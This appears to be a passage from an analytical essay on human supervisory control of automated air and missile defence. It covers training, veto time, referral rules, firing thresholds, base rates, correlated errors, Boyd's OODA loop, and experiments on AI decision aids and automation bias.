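*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compares how long people took to qualify for similar jobs. A US Patriot tactical control officer could qualify in about eight months and an enlisted assistant in about nine, although more than half of the assistant's initial course covered maintenance. An Israeli tactical control officer needed at least 31 months, and a US air traffic controller 28 to 40. Research cited in the paper suggests that reaching an entry level of expertise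 in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work.

The comparison is limited because the US figures are estimates from conversations with experts, the Israeli total includes time serving in a unit, and the report doesn't compare how well the three groups decide. Hawley and his colleagues don't claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers have found the right length of training. But it is hard to defend giving Patriot crews less than a third as much preparation when their mistakes can kill within seconds.

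The content of the training mattered too. The Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticised the training for "rote drills". A crew that has memorised a sequence can do well in a test and still not recognise a false track. Hawley and colleagues recommend practice under an expert who explains why each decision was good or bad. They also warn against simply adding the 2003 errors to the exercises, because crews may then learn to recognise those errors and miss different ones.

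Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question the system's classifications and giving them practice on cases like those of 2003. But training had not become much longer, and people still left the job before they were fully proficient.

Patriot soldiers also thought understanding the system was important. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 of them and had them rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 the worst. In the 26 rankings analysed, an incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9. Having to manage the settings and control fire at the same time averaged 2.8, the lowest score. This suggests that soldiers may worry less about an operator being busy than about one not understanding the system.

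Automation bias averaged 3.0, which is weak evidence that it is rare, since people may not notice it in themselves. The warrant officers who specialise in the system were more concerned about it than other soldiers, though the groups were too small to compare statistically.

Practice can preserve some of these skills. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift or, where that is impractical, time in a simulator. A Patriot crew could identify routine traffic by hand before checking the system's classification. Simulators are less useful for faults nobody has foreseen, so she recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

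### When a supervisor can use the veto

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a scale with ten levels of automation. At level 5, the computer acts only if the operator approves, as in AI-assisted command. At level 6, the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the operator. A system described as level 6 works like level 7 if the time is too short for the operator to veto.

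A usable veto requires several things before launch:

- An alert tells the supervisor that a shot is pending, because they can't be expected to spot it after hours of watching.
- The supervisor knows that the system will fire unless they stop it.
- They have evidence that could show the machine is wrong, such as a radio reply or a second sensor.
- They have enough time to weigh that evidence.
- They can stop the shot quickly and without asking permission.

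Time is often the hardest thing to give operators. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, reports that Patriot's automatic mode gives operators about 15 seconds to reject a shot. It argues that this is too short to sort out false targets or settle doubts about whether an aircraft is friendly.

The queue model gives a rough estimate of how often the supervisor finishes a check in time. If a check takes 10 seconds on average and varies as before, the supervisor finishes within 15 seconds 78% of the time. If they first need 5 seconds to understand the situation, this falls to 63%. If they have to check another track first, it falls to 44%, even without those 5 seconds. The supervisor may also finish in time but reach the wrong answer.

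If an overloaded operator decides late, an enemy missile may get through under AI-assisted command, because the system doesn't fire at a track without approval. Under preauthorised defence, the system fires even though nobody has checked the track, and may destroy a friendly aircraft.

Holding fire until the last useful moment can give the supervisor much longer to veto the shot. In the earlier example of the damaged jet, the crew had about four minutes, and a supervisor with an alert and a working radio could make good use of that time. If a missile leaves only two seconds, the supervisor has no practical chance to use the veto, so the safeguards have to be in the rule and in the decision to switch it on.

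### Which tracks to refer to a person

Cummings and colleagues cite research showing that more automation generally lowers workload in routine operations. They also describe an experiment in which operators supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight without steering them by hand. The operators performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both a slow and a fast pace. The experiment shows that supervision takes effort too, but 16 is not a limit for air defence, because Tomahawks are attack weapons.

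If a person can check only some of the tracks, the system needs a rule for choosing them. Kaza and colleagues propose comparing, for each track, the expected loss if the machine decides alone with the expected loss if a person decides while handling w tracks. The machine refers the w tracks for which a person would reduce the expected loss most. It repeats the calculation for different values of w and picks the one with the lowest total expected loss.

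One experiment tested how accuracy changes with load by giving volunteers 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to classify in two minutes. A volunteer who followed the decision tree correctly would identify 87% of hostile objects and wrongly label 4.6% of harmless ones as hostile. The results roughly fitted a simple model in which a person classifies ten objects and the computer labels the rest at random. With 15 objects, the model predicts that 75% of hostile objects will be identified and 20% of harmless ones will be labelled hostile.

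Much of this decline comes from the experiment's design, which labelled unfinished objects at random. The decline therefore reflects running out of time more than strain on judgment. The 28 participants were also members of the public, and the researchers excluded 10 of them for completing too few tasks.

The accuracy figures can still illustrate the rule. The researchers set the penalty for calling a harmless object hostile at 8 and the penalty for missing a hostile one at 12. The table shows the expected penalty of each choice for four tracks. It uses the decision tree's accuracy for a light workload and the simple model's accuracy at 15 objects for a heavy workload.

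| Machine's estimate that the track is hostile | Machine decides | Person decides, light load | Person decides, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.61 |
| 15% | 1.80 | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 2.16 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 1.50 | 2.97 |

The operator should handle the 40% track whether or not they are overloaded. The 15% track is worth referring to them only when they have time. The machine does better than the operator on the two tracks it is surest about.

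A second experiment produced valid results from 14 participants. Each participant's data covered 12 rounds in which this rule decided the referrals and 12 in which the machine referred seven of 30 objects at random. The rule produced significantly lower costs, though random referral is an easy policy to beat. In computer simulations, referring a fixed number of well-chosen tracks worked almost as well as varying the number, which suggests that choosing the right tracks matters more than constantly adjusting the operator's load.

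Whether a person or the machine should decide also depends on how bad each error is. If destroying an airliner is three times as bad as letting a missile hit the ship, the penalty for wrongly calling a harmless track hostile should be 36 instead of 8. Under a light load, even the 95% track should then go to a person, with an expected penalty of 1.56 compared with 1.80 for the machine. Under a heavy load, the machine should keep it. A commander who adopts this rule has to accept that the machine will make more of the dangerous decisions during the heaviest attacks.

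The rule's more basic weakness is that it relies on the machine's own estimate. If a faulty track looks 99% hostile, the machine may never refer it to a person. Conklin and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in their untested proposal for submarine crews. Their system would estimate the crew's load from information such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels, and send fewer minor cyber alerts when the load was high. It would also save the withheld alerts for later inspection and regularly make a person review a sample. Sampling keeps people in practice and may reveal a pattern of errors, but it won't reliably prevent the first mistaken shot.

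### Quiet watches, moderate attacks and saturation

Under the same arrangement, an operator can be bored in the morning and overwhelmed in the afternoon. The table applies the earlier numbers to three situations. It assumes one operator, 10 seconds for an unaided decision or check, 4 seconds for an aided decision, and 15 seconds for a veto.

| Situation | Human command | AI-assisted command | Preauthorised defence |
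|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet watch, two aircraft an hour | 20 s of decisions an hour | 8 s of decisions an hour, plus false alerts | No decisions unless the supervisor intervenes |
| Moderate attack, three to five tracks a minute | 20 to 60 s per track | 5 to 6 s per track | Machine fires; supervisor can check a lone track, but may miss one of a pair |
| Saturation, 20 tracks at once and a 55 s window | Decisions on 5 | Decisions on 13 | Machine can fire at all 20; supervisor checks about 1 before launch |

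No arrangement gives people much to do on a quiet watch, so crews can get bored even under human command. They do, however, identify every aircraft themselves and get to know the local traffic. AI-assisted command can preserve some of this benefit if people make their own identification before seeing the AI's. Preauthorised defence is the least useful on a quiet watch, because there is no attack to justify the risk of a mistaken shot and the supervisor gets no practice.

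AI-assisted command works best in a moderate attack. It cuts the delay from up to a minute to a few seconds, and the operator can use some of the time saved to examine a doubtful track. This depends on the software producing few false alerts.

When many targets arrive at once, fire authorised in advance has the advantage, at least against targets as distinctive as ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts automation against these missiles but warns that operators who distrust the system and supervise it too closely can prevent it from working as intended.

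A large drone raid is harder because friendly aircraft may be in the same area. Suppose 20 drones appear together and the crew has 80 seconds, as it did when the radar detected a drone only at 10 km. The system handles the clear cases and refers the doubtful ones to the operator, who takes 10 seconds to check each. If four are doubtful, the operator can check them all in 40 seconds. If jamming makes ten doubtful, the operator has time for only eight, so the commander has to decide beforehand whether the system fires at tracks that nobody has checked.

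## Why faster processing is not the same as better judgment

A commander who decides in advance whether a system may fire at unchecked tracks weighs two possible mistakes. The formula used earlier to compare disconnecting a laptop with shooting down an airliner also shows which part of this decision a faster computer can help with.

### The firing threshold

For air defence, let p be the chance that a track is hostile, F the cost of shooting down something harmless, and M the cost of letting an attacker through. As before, firing is the better choice when its expected loss, (1 − p) × F, is smaller than the expected loss from holding fire, p × M. This means when

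p > F/(F + M)

The chance that the interceptor misses makes no difference, provided it is equally likely to hit either kind of target.

Medical researchers have proposed the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain and no further test is available, though doctors haven't widely adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The two formulas are identical if M replaces B and F replaces H. Only the ratio of F to M matters, so an officer doesn't have to assign a value to a life. The ratios below are illustrations.

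| Cost of shooting something harmless, compared with letting the attacker through | Fire when p is above |
|---|---|
| One hundredth (a friendly drone, when the attacker may be a missile aimed at the ship) | 1% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Three times | 75% |
| 99 times (an airliner, when the attacker may be a small drone heading for empty ground) | 99% |

If a track has an 80% chance of being hostile, the crew should fire under every ratio except the last. A faster computer could produce the 80% figure ten seconds sooner, but the crew would still need to know which ratio applied.

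 Scurich (2022), who applied similar reasoning to the screening of airline passengers, calls the choice of an acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment".

The threshold also depends on the rest of the defences. Suppose firing on a harmless track is three times as bad as failing to fire on a missile, so the crew should fire when the probability that the track is a missile is above 75%. If an inner layer would stop 80% of missiles, and the crew will know what the track is before that layer has to fire, the expected harm from holding fire falls to a fifth and the threshold rises to 94%.

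Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) make a broader version of this argument in *Prediction and Judgment*. They write that machine learning makes prediction easier, and so makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, because prediction depends on them to be useful. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, summarises their sense of judgment as determining how best to act in line with goals and values. That covers the choice of F and M, but deciding how far to trust the evidence would partly count as prediction.

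Supporters of preauthorised defence can fairly answer that people may choose F and M beforehand and leave the machine to apply them. The formula allows this, but the values must still fit the situation when the system fires, and they can go out of date quickly. According to War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser consider whether they should. If ceasefire talks began this morning, shooting down a manned aircraft by mistake may do far more harm than it would have when officers wrote the rule last week.

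Software can also hide the choice. An essay published by CSIS predicts that the line between machine prediction and human judgment will blur, and a "hostile" label on a screen is an example. To show a label instead of a percentage, a designer has to pick a cut-off, which implies a ratio of F to M even if no one discussed it.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, treats a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from the amount of evidence they require before acting. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with two imaginary people taking a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces they have seen and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. For the other, the figures are 98% and 50%. On the theory's usual assumptions, their memories are equally good, but the second person requires less evidence before saying yes. Similarly,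 engineers can make a defence system react sooner and catch more attackers by reducing the evidence it requires, without making it any better at telling a missile from an airliner.

### How common attackers are

Suppose an alarm goes off for 95% of attackers and, wrongly, for 5% of harmless tracks. If the alarm goes off, the chance that the track is hostile also depends on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile, so it need not be 95%. The table shows the calculation for 10,000 tracks.

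| | 1 track in 100 is hostile | Half the tracks are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers that set off the alarm | 95 of 100 | 4,750 of 5,000 |
| Harmless tracks that set off the alarm | 495 of 9,900 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Chance that a flagged track is hostile | 16% | 95% |

With a threshold of 75%, the crew should hold fire in the quiet case and shoot in the heavy attack, even though the alarm is the same. The alarm alone justifies firing only if at least 14 in 100 tracks are hostile. A faster alarm would not change any of these numbers.

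Real base rates can be much lower. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, reported that Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. At that ratio, the alarm in the example would be right about once in 240 times. For 95% of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one friendly flight in 91,000, which is more than twice the number flown in the campaign.

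Patriot must have been far more accurate than the example, which would have flagged about 2,000 friendly flights. But the Board pointed out that some 60 Patriot units could each observe many friendly flights. That made millions of observations possible, so even very rare failures could kill a friendly crew. The Board concluded that the largely automatic procedures, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for these conditions. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, since at least eight of the nine interceptions worked.

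Nobody knows the base rate exactly during a war, and it can change within minutes. Software can estimate it from recent tracks, but the first missile of a surprise attack arrives when the recent rate is zero.

### What waiting can buy

Now suppose 1 track in 100 is hostile and the crew waits for a reading from a second sensor. The second sensor has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first's. Among the tracks already flagged, it also flags about 90 of the 95 attackers and about 25 of the 495 harmless tracks. A track flagged twice therefore has about a 78.5% chance of being hostile, up from 16% after one flag. If the second reading is clear instead, the chance drops back to 1%.

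Suppose an attacker that gets through counts as a loss of 1, a harmless aircraft shot down counts as a loss of 3, and every shot hits. Over the 10,000 tracks, firing at the first alarm leads to a total loss of 1,490, nearly all of it from shooting down harmless aircraft. The total is 100 if the defender never fires, and 84 if the defender fires only after two alarms and the wait itself does no harm.

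Running the same software again on the same radar echoes adds no such evidence, because it flags the same 590 tracks, of which 16% are hostile. A separate sensor can also be less independent than it seems. If it also flags half the harmless tracks that the first sensor flags, perhaps because jamming affects both, the chance that a track flagged by both is hostile rises only to 27%.

AI can remove much of the computing delay, which is the time between the arrival of data and the result of the calculation. It cannot remove the evidence delay, which is the time until there is new information to use, such as an aircraft's turn, a radio reply or a reading from a second sensor. AI might predict that the aircraft will turn away, but a prediction from existing data is not the same as seeing it happen.

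In the 2003 campaign, some of the evidence never reached the Patriot crews. The Defense Science Board found that the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The military friend-or-foe system also performed very poorly. A faster processor in the control cabin would not have brought in tracks from a radar aircraft or made a friendly aircraft's transponder reply.

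A missing reply is weak evidence that a target is hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire for the US Congress, predicted that most shooters would hesitate to fire on a target if their only reason was that it had failed to answer. It treats an answer as good evidence that the target is friendly, and no answer as leaving its identity unknown. It also reproduces a US Army breakdown of 58 friendly-fire incidents involving direct fire in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, which attributes 45% to poor coordination and 26% to misidentified targets. Identifying targets faster may therefore do nothing about the most common cause in these incidents, although they don't give a rate for modern air defence.

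### Deception and unfamiliar conditions

Waiting for evidence works less well when an enemy controls what the evidence looks like. Suppose half the tracks are hostile, and the attacker starts sending cruise missiles along an airline corridor at an airliner's height and speed. The alarm, which used to catch 95% of hostile tracks, now catches only half. The chance that a track is hostile even though it didn't set off the alarm rises from 5% to 34%. The software will still clear such tracks just as quickly, and if nobody has noticed the change, the screen will still show 5%.

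Goldfarb and Lindsay expect both data and judgment to become attractive targets as armed forces rely more on AI. An enemy can attack data with false signals. Judgment is harder to attack, but an enemy that hits a crowded building can make the defenders more afraid of letting anything through. In the formula, this raises M and lowers the threshold, so the defenders become more willing to fire at doubtful tracks, including friendly ones. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), describes human judgment in its subtitle as both an organisational strength and a strategic liability.

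Conditions can change without any deception. If a new type of friendly aircraft raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%, a flagged track has an 83% chance of being hostile when half of all tracks are hostile, but less than a 5% chance when only 1 in 100 is. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that errors spread through later decisions when people trust a tool beyond its tested reliability. His argument is plausible, but one of the incidents he lists is a strike caused by wrong coordinates, which is weak evidence about AI.

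### One error in many places

Software can also repeat one mistake in many places at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied algorithms that screen applicants for jobs and loans. They proved that a group can make worse decisions overall when all its members use the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone. This can happen without an unexpected shock.

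Air defence differs from hiring, and shared errors don't always make it worse. The table covers three ships watching the same track, each with a 5% chance of flagging a harmless aircraft as hostile and a 5% chance of missing an attacker. It compares ships that err independently with ships that always make the same mistake.

| When the ships fire | Independent errors: harmless aircraft fired on | Independent errors: attacker missed | Identical errors: either mistake |
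|---|---|---|---|
| Any one ship raises an alarm | 14% | 0.01% | 5% |
| At least two agree | 0.7% | 0.7% | 5% |
| All three agree | 0.01% | 14% | 5% |

If each of the three ships can fire on its own, independent errors are more dangerous for a friendly pilot than identical ones, because the pilot is at risk if any one ship is wrong. Independent errors become an advantage when the ships compare results before firing. If the ships all make the same errors, comparing doesn't help because their agreement adds no evidence.

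Ships that use the same model view a target from different angles and with different radars, so their errors won't be perfectly correlated, although *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes errors that way when different institutions use the same model. Separate models may still make similar mistakes if they share components. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this on a large scale.

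Models can also agree without any fault in their design. Jo (2026) warns in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline used for comparison. Some cases are hard for everybody, so even well-designed systems will tend to fail on them together. A friendly jet flying low, fast and silent would probably be such a case.

Designers can reduce the problem somewhat. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A navy could give neighbouring ships different models without making any ship less accurate, though it would have to test and maintain all of them. Human crews can share errors too, especially if they learned from the same exercises. Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault can correct it on every ship at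 once.

### When saved seconds improve the decision

Slow computing can prevent a crew from getting better evidence. Suppose an officer has 40 seconds to decide. Classifying the track takes 25 seconds, and the officer doesn't know to call it by radio until that is done. The call and reply take another 20 seconds, so the reply comes 5 seconds too late. If software cuts classification to 2 seconds, the reply arrives after 22 seconds and the officer has 18 seconds left to consider it.

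If the radio call is as informative as the second sensor was, the officer can now act on a chance of either 78.5% or 1% instead of 16%, so faster processing improves the decision. But if the crew fires as soon as the classification appears, the same software only makes the shot 23 seconds earlier, and the chance is still 16%.

More computing can also extract more information from the same data, for example by comparing an echo with a larger library of aircraft. If this cut false alarms from 5% to 0.1%, a track that set off a single alarm would have a 91% chance of being hostile, even if only 1 track in 100 were hostile. The gain would come from telling hostile tracks from harmless ones more accurately, but a ship might have time for the larger comparison only because its computer was fast.

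The Cipher Brief's contributor raises a harder objection to human checking. If reviewers independently redo the machine's work, they lose much of the benefit of using it, but if they don't, their purpose is unclear. In air defence, a reviewer's usefulness depends on which sources they consult. An officer who studies the same screen again comes close to rerunning the software, while one who radios the aircraft may learn something the machine didn't have in its data. An officer with no other source adds little to the estimate of p, though they may still notice that F or M has changed.

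Waiting can also be the worse judgment. In the earlier example of a heavy attack, half of 10,000 tracks are hostile. With the penalties still at 1 and 3, firing at the first alarm gives a total penalty of 1,000, and waiting for a second alarm gives 525 if the delay is harmless. But if the delay lets through more than about 10.5% of the attackers that the crew would otherwise have stopped, firing at once is better. The threshold formula applies at the last moment of the decision window, when no more evidence can arrive in time. Before then, the crew has to weigh what another reading may reveal against the harm the delay may do.

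The Office of Technology Assessment found the same tension in war more generally. Friendly fire caused 24% of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, and in many cases the shooter engaged quickly despite being in no imminent danger. More deliberate rules might have saved those lives. But the Office also warned that overly strict rules can increase losses from enemy fire by more than they reduce losses from friendly fire, and that fighting more slowly in 1991 might have ruined the plan to surround the Iraqi forces.

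### Boyd's cycle and the faster side

Arguments for speed often rely on the OODA loop, a description of conflict as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. In the popular version, whichever side completes the cycle faster wins. The Cipher Brief's contributor uses the loop to argue that AI can cut the time needed to observe and orient to almost nothing, so that the human decision limits how fast the cycle can run.

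Boyd did say things very close to this. In his briefing slides, in Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, he recommends operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better still, getting inside the adversary's cycle. Slightly East of New (2010), a website on his ideas, also quotes him: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

Boyd valued speed because he thought rapid changes confuse people. He started from dogfights, in which a pilot who can switch manoeuvres faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed, and disorder follows. This mechanism hardly applies to a missile already in flight, which a ship's crew cannot confuse by deciding in 2 seconds instead of 10. The crew needs to be fast because the missile will arrive soon. Boyd's mechanism fits better over a longer campaign, when quick responses might disrupt the plans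 of the people launching the missiles.

Boyd also called orientation the most important part of the loop, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. By orientation he meant an understanding of the world formed by heritage, culture, experience and unfolding events. Classifying a track is a small part of that, so AI that classifies tracks instantly still leaves most of orientation to be done. Boyd also complained that institutions had responded to a series of American command failures by asking for more sensors, computers and displays. He warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and eventually chaos.

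Several of Boyd's interpreters reject the simple reading. In his introduction to the Air University edition, Grant Hammond writes that rapidity includes knowing when to speed up or slow down. In *Boyd's OODA Loop (It's Not What You Think)*, Richards (2012) writes that Boyd drew only one sketch of the loop and that it looks little like the common version. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* quotes Boyd's close associate Chuck Spinney as saying that Boyd came to see quickness as crucial and that a focus on absolute speed can mislead. In the thesis *Shaping and Adapting*, Tremblay, a US Marine Corps major, blames a misunderstanding of Boyd for too much emphasis on absolute speed and too little on relative speed and effectiveness.

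Some of these writers admire Boyd and are defending him against a cruder version of his ideas, and his slides are terse enough to support more than one reading. His evidence is also limited. His examples of fast tempo, which include Germany's defeat of France in 1940, American jets in Korea and an Israeli raid in 1976, are all successes he chose to illustrate his idea, so they can't show how often the faster side loses.

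Boyd's theory may be more useful for understanding the attacker. Price (2023), drawing on one of Boyd's briefings, argues that uncertainty and doubt make an opponent's decisions both slower and worse. An attacker who mixes missiles, decoys and aircraft that look civilian is trying to affect the defenders' decisions in this way. If the defenders respond by firing sooner at every doubtful track, they may shoot down their own returning pilots. The Defense Science Board proposed safe return corridors, which would give crews better evidence about who was approaching, although an enemy who discovered the corridors could try to use them too.

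## What experiments have found about AI advice under time pressure

Faster advice can give an officer more time to check it, or it can lead the officer to act on a mistake sooner. Experiments can show which is more common. The US Air Force's published results from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials are good evidence that software can produce options quickly, but weaker evidence that people then make better decisions.

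### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

For two weeks in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team wrote software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control station. The task was to choose the best available weapon for destroying a target already identified. *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), by a DefenseScoop reporter who watched part of the trial, describes the scenario as an attack into enemy territory. The battle managers first did the job unaided. The developers then tested their software in 45-minute simulations and improved it with the battle managers' feedback.

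The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Other officials' figures differ. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that the recommendations came 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about 8 seconds. By those figures, the software was about 120 times faster but produced only about three times as many plans. The two officers may have been describing different tools or problems.

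The accuracy results are vaguer. The official account describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" but gives no error rate for the people, so both could have done well or both badly. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single correction would have raised this above 90%. Claude said that some of the plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example, in which the software matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud. A busy officer who hadn't checked the weather might well approve that match.

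The published speeds are mostly for producing recommendations, which somebody still has to check. By Claude's figures, an officer could spend about 95 seconds checking each of the ten plans and still finish within the 16 minutes that people needed for three. A ship's crew with 55 seconds to decide would have less than 5 seconds for each.

More options can make checking harder, too. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading 300 options at 5 seconds each would take 25 minutes. The tools ranked their suggestions, so nobody had to read them all, but the quality of the top few then matters much more than the total number.

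DASH 2 is relevant to one part of air defence, matching interceptors to targets. The battle managers started with an identified target, so the trial didn't test whether software helps a crew tell a missile from an airliner.

### DASH 3: the best tool and typical people

The third trial, in September 2025, required more complete plans. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid.

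The Air Force scored the plans itself. Its account doesn't name the scorers, describe their method or give the number of participants. Readers therefore can't tell whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. That knowledge could have influenced how they treated doubtful plans.

The comparison is also between the best software and typical people. Picking the best of several results overstates the winner's ability even if all the competitors are equally good. Suppose seven tools each produce 30 plans, and each plan has an 80% chance of being workable. The highest of the seven scores will average nearly 90% through luck alone. Luck on that scale can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but it would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or a typical tool with a typical team.

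Ohlund acknowledges other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems that also involved other kinds of forces, with an hour to solve them. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers, and people often forgot or misremembered the details under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and converted the written briefings so that its software could use them. The 48% therefore partly measures how well people handle new material in a hurry, whereas an air defence crew should know its own weapons much better.

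The simulation couldn't fully represent weather either, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures and delays themselves. The 97% may therefore be weak evidence about mistakes like overlooking cloud when choosing an infrared weapon.

Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's suggestions "80% solutions" and found them a good starting point. Planners can correct the flaws in such a plan if they have a few minutes to spare, but a crew that fires at the wrong aircraft can't undo the mistake after the missile hits.

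The Air Force ran a larger trial in May 2026. Ohlund told DefenseScoop afterwards that early trends again showed much faster decisions, though analysts were still working on the data. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later trial that also collected data on workload. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the Air Force Research Laboratory's part in DASH, said that a well-designed combination of people and software can free an operator's attention.

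### Advice that is usually right

Experiments on wrong advice need to record when the advice is wrong and what people do with it. The Tomahawk experiment described earlier mainly tested how many missiles an operator could supervise. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied imperfect advice in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people matched friendly units with enemy targets, using some decision aids that only organised the information and others that recommended what to do.

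When the aids were right, people decided faster with them than without them. When a usually reliable aid made a mistake, accuracy fell more if the aid recommended a decision than if it only organised information. With less reliable aids, mistakes by either type reduced accuracy. The experiment was small, but it supports the TADMUS designers' preference for showing officers the situation as well as an instruction.

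A reliable aid can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew may be least prepared for a mistake when the system has been right for weeks. A more accurate aid still gives people fewer wrong answers to accept, so the finding is not a reason for a commander to prefer a worse one.

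### West Point cadets and a matched public sample

Kahn and colleagues also ran their own experiment in May 2025, in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet identified ten aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some of the clues were obscured.

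In most rounds, the cadets then received a second opinion and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, and published it in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those who knew a little about AI were more likely to trust the algorithm too much, which is known as automation bias, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compared the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

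To compare the cadets with similar civilians, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. They recorded automation bias when someone first gave the right answer, then switched to the AI's wrong one.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
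|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, out of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures are more useful because they cover only the rounds in which the mistake was possible, and they allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, and the public between one time in six and one time in five.

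The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made almost no difference to the matched public. This is encouraging if the description of the testing is accurate.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Their own analysis gives some reason for doubt: people's background in AI didn't predict who would follow wrong advice once the model accounted for which group they belonged to. The cadets were also much better at the task. With two possible answers, the public's 52% in practice was barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of what the study counts as automation bias may have been sensible. The adjustment for practice scores should account for part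 of this, but the practice rounds had no time limit.

The two surveys also took place three years apart, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The cadets were all students, and none had to identify real aircraft while under attack.

The study's figures for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, are 44% for the cadets and 45% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. But these figures are harder to interpret, because the measure appears to include people who were right from the start and so had no reason to switch.

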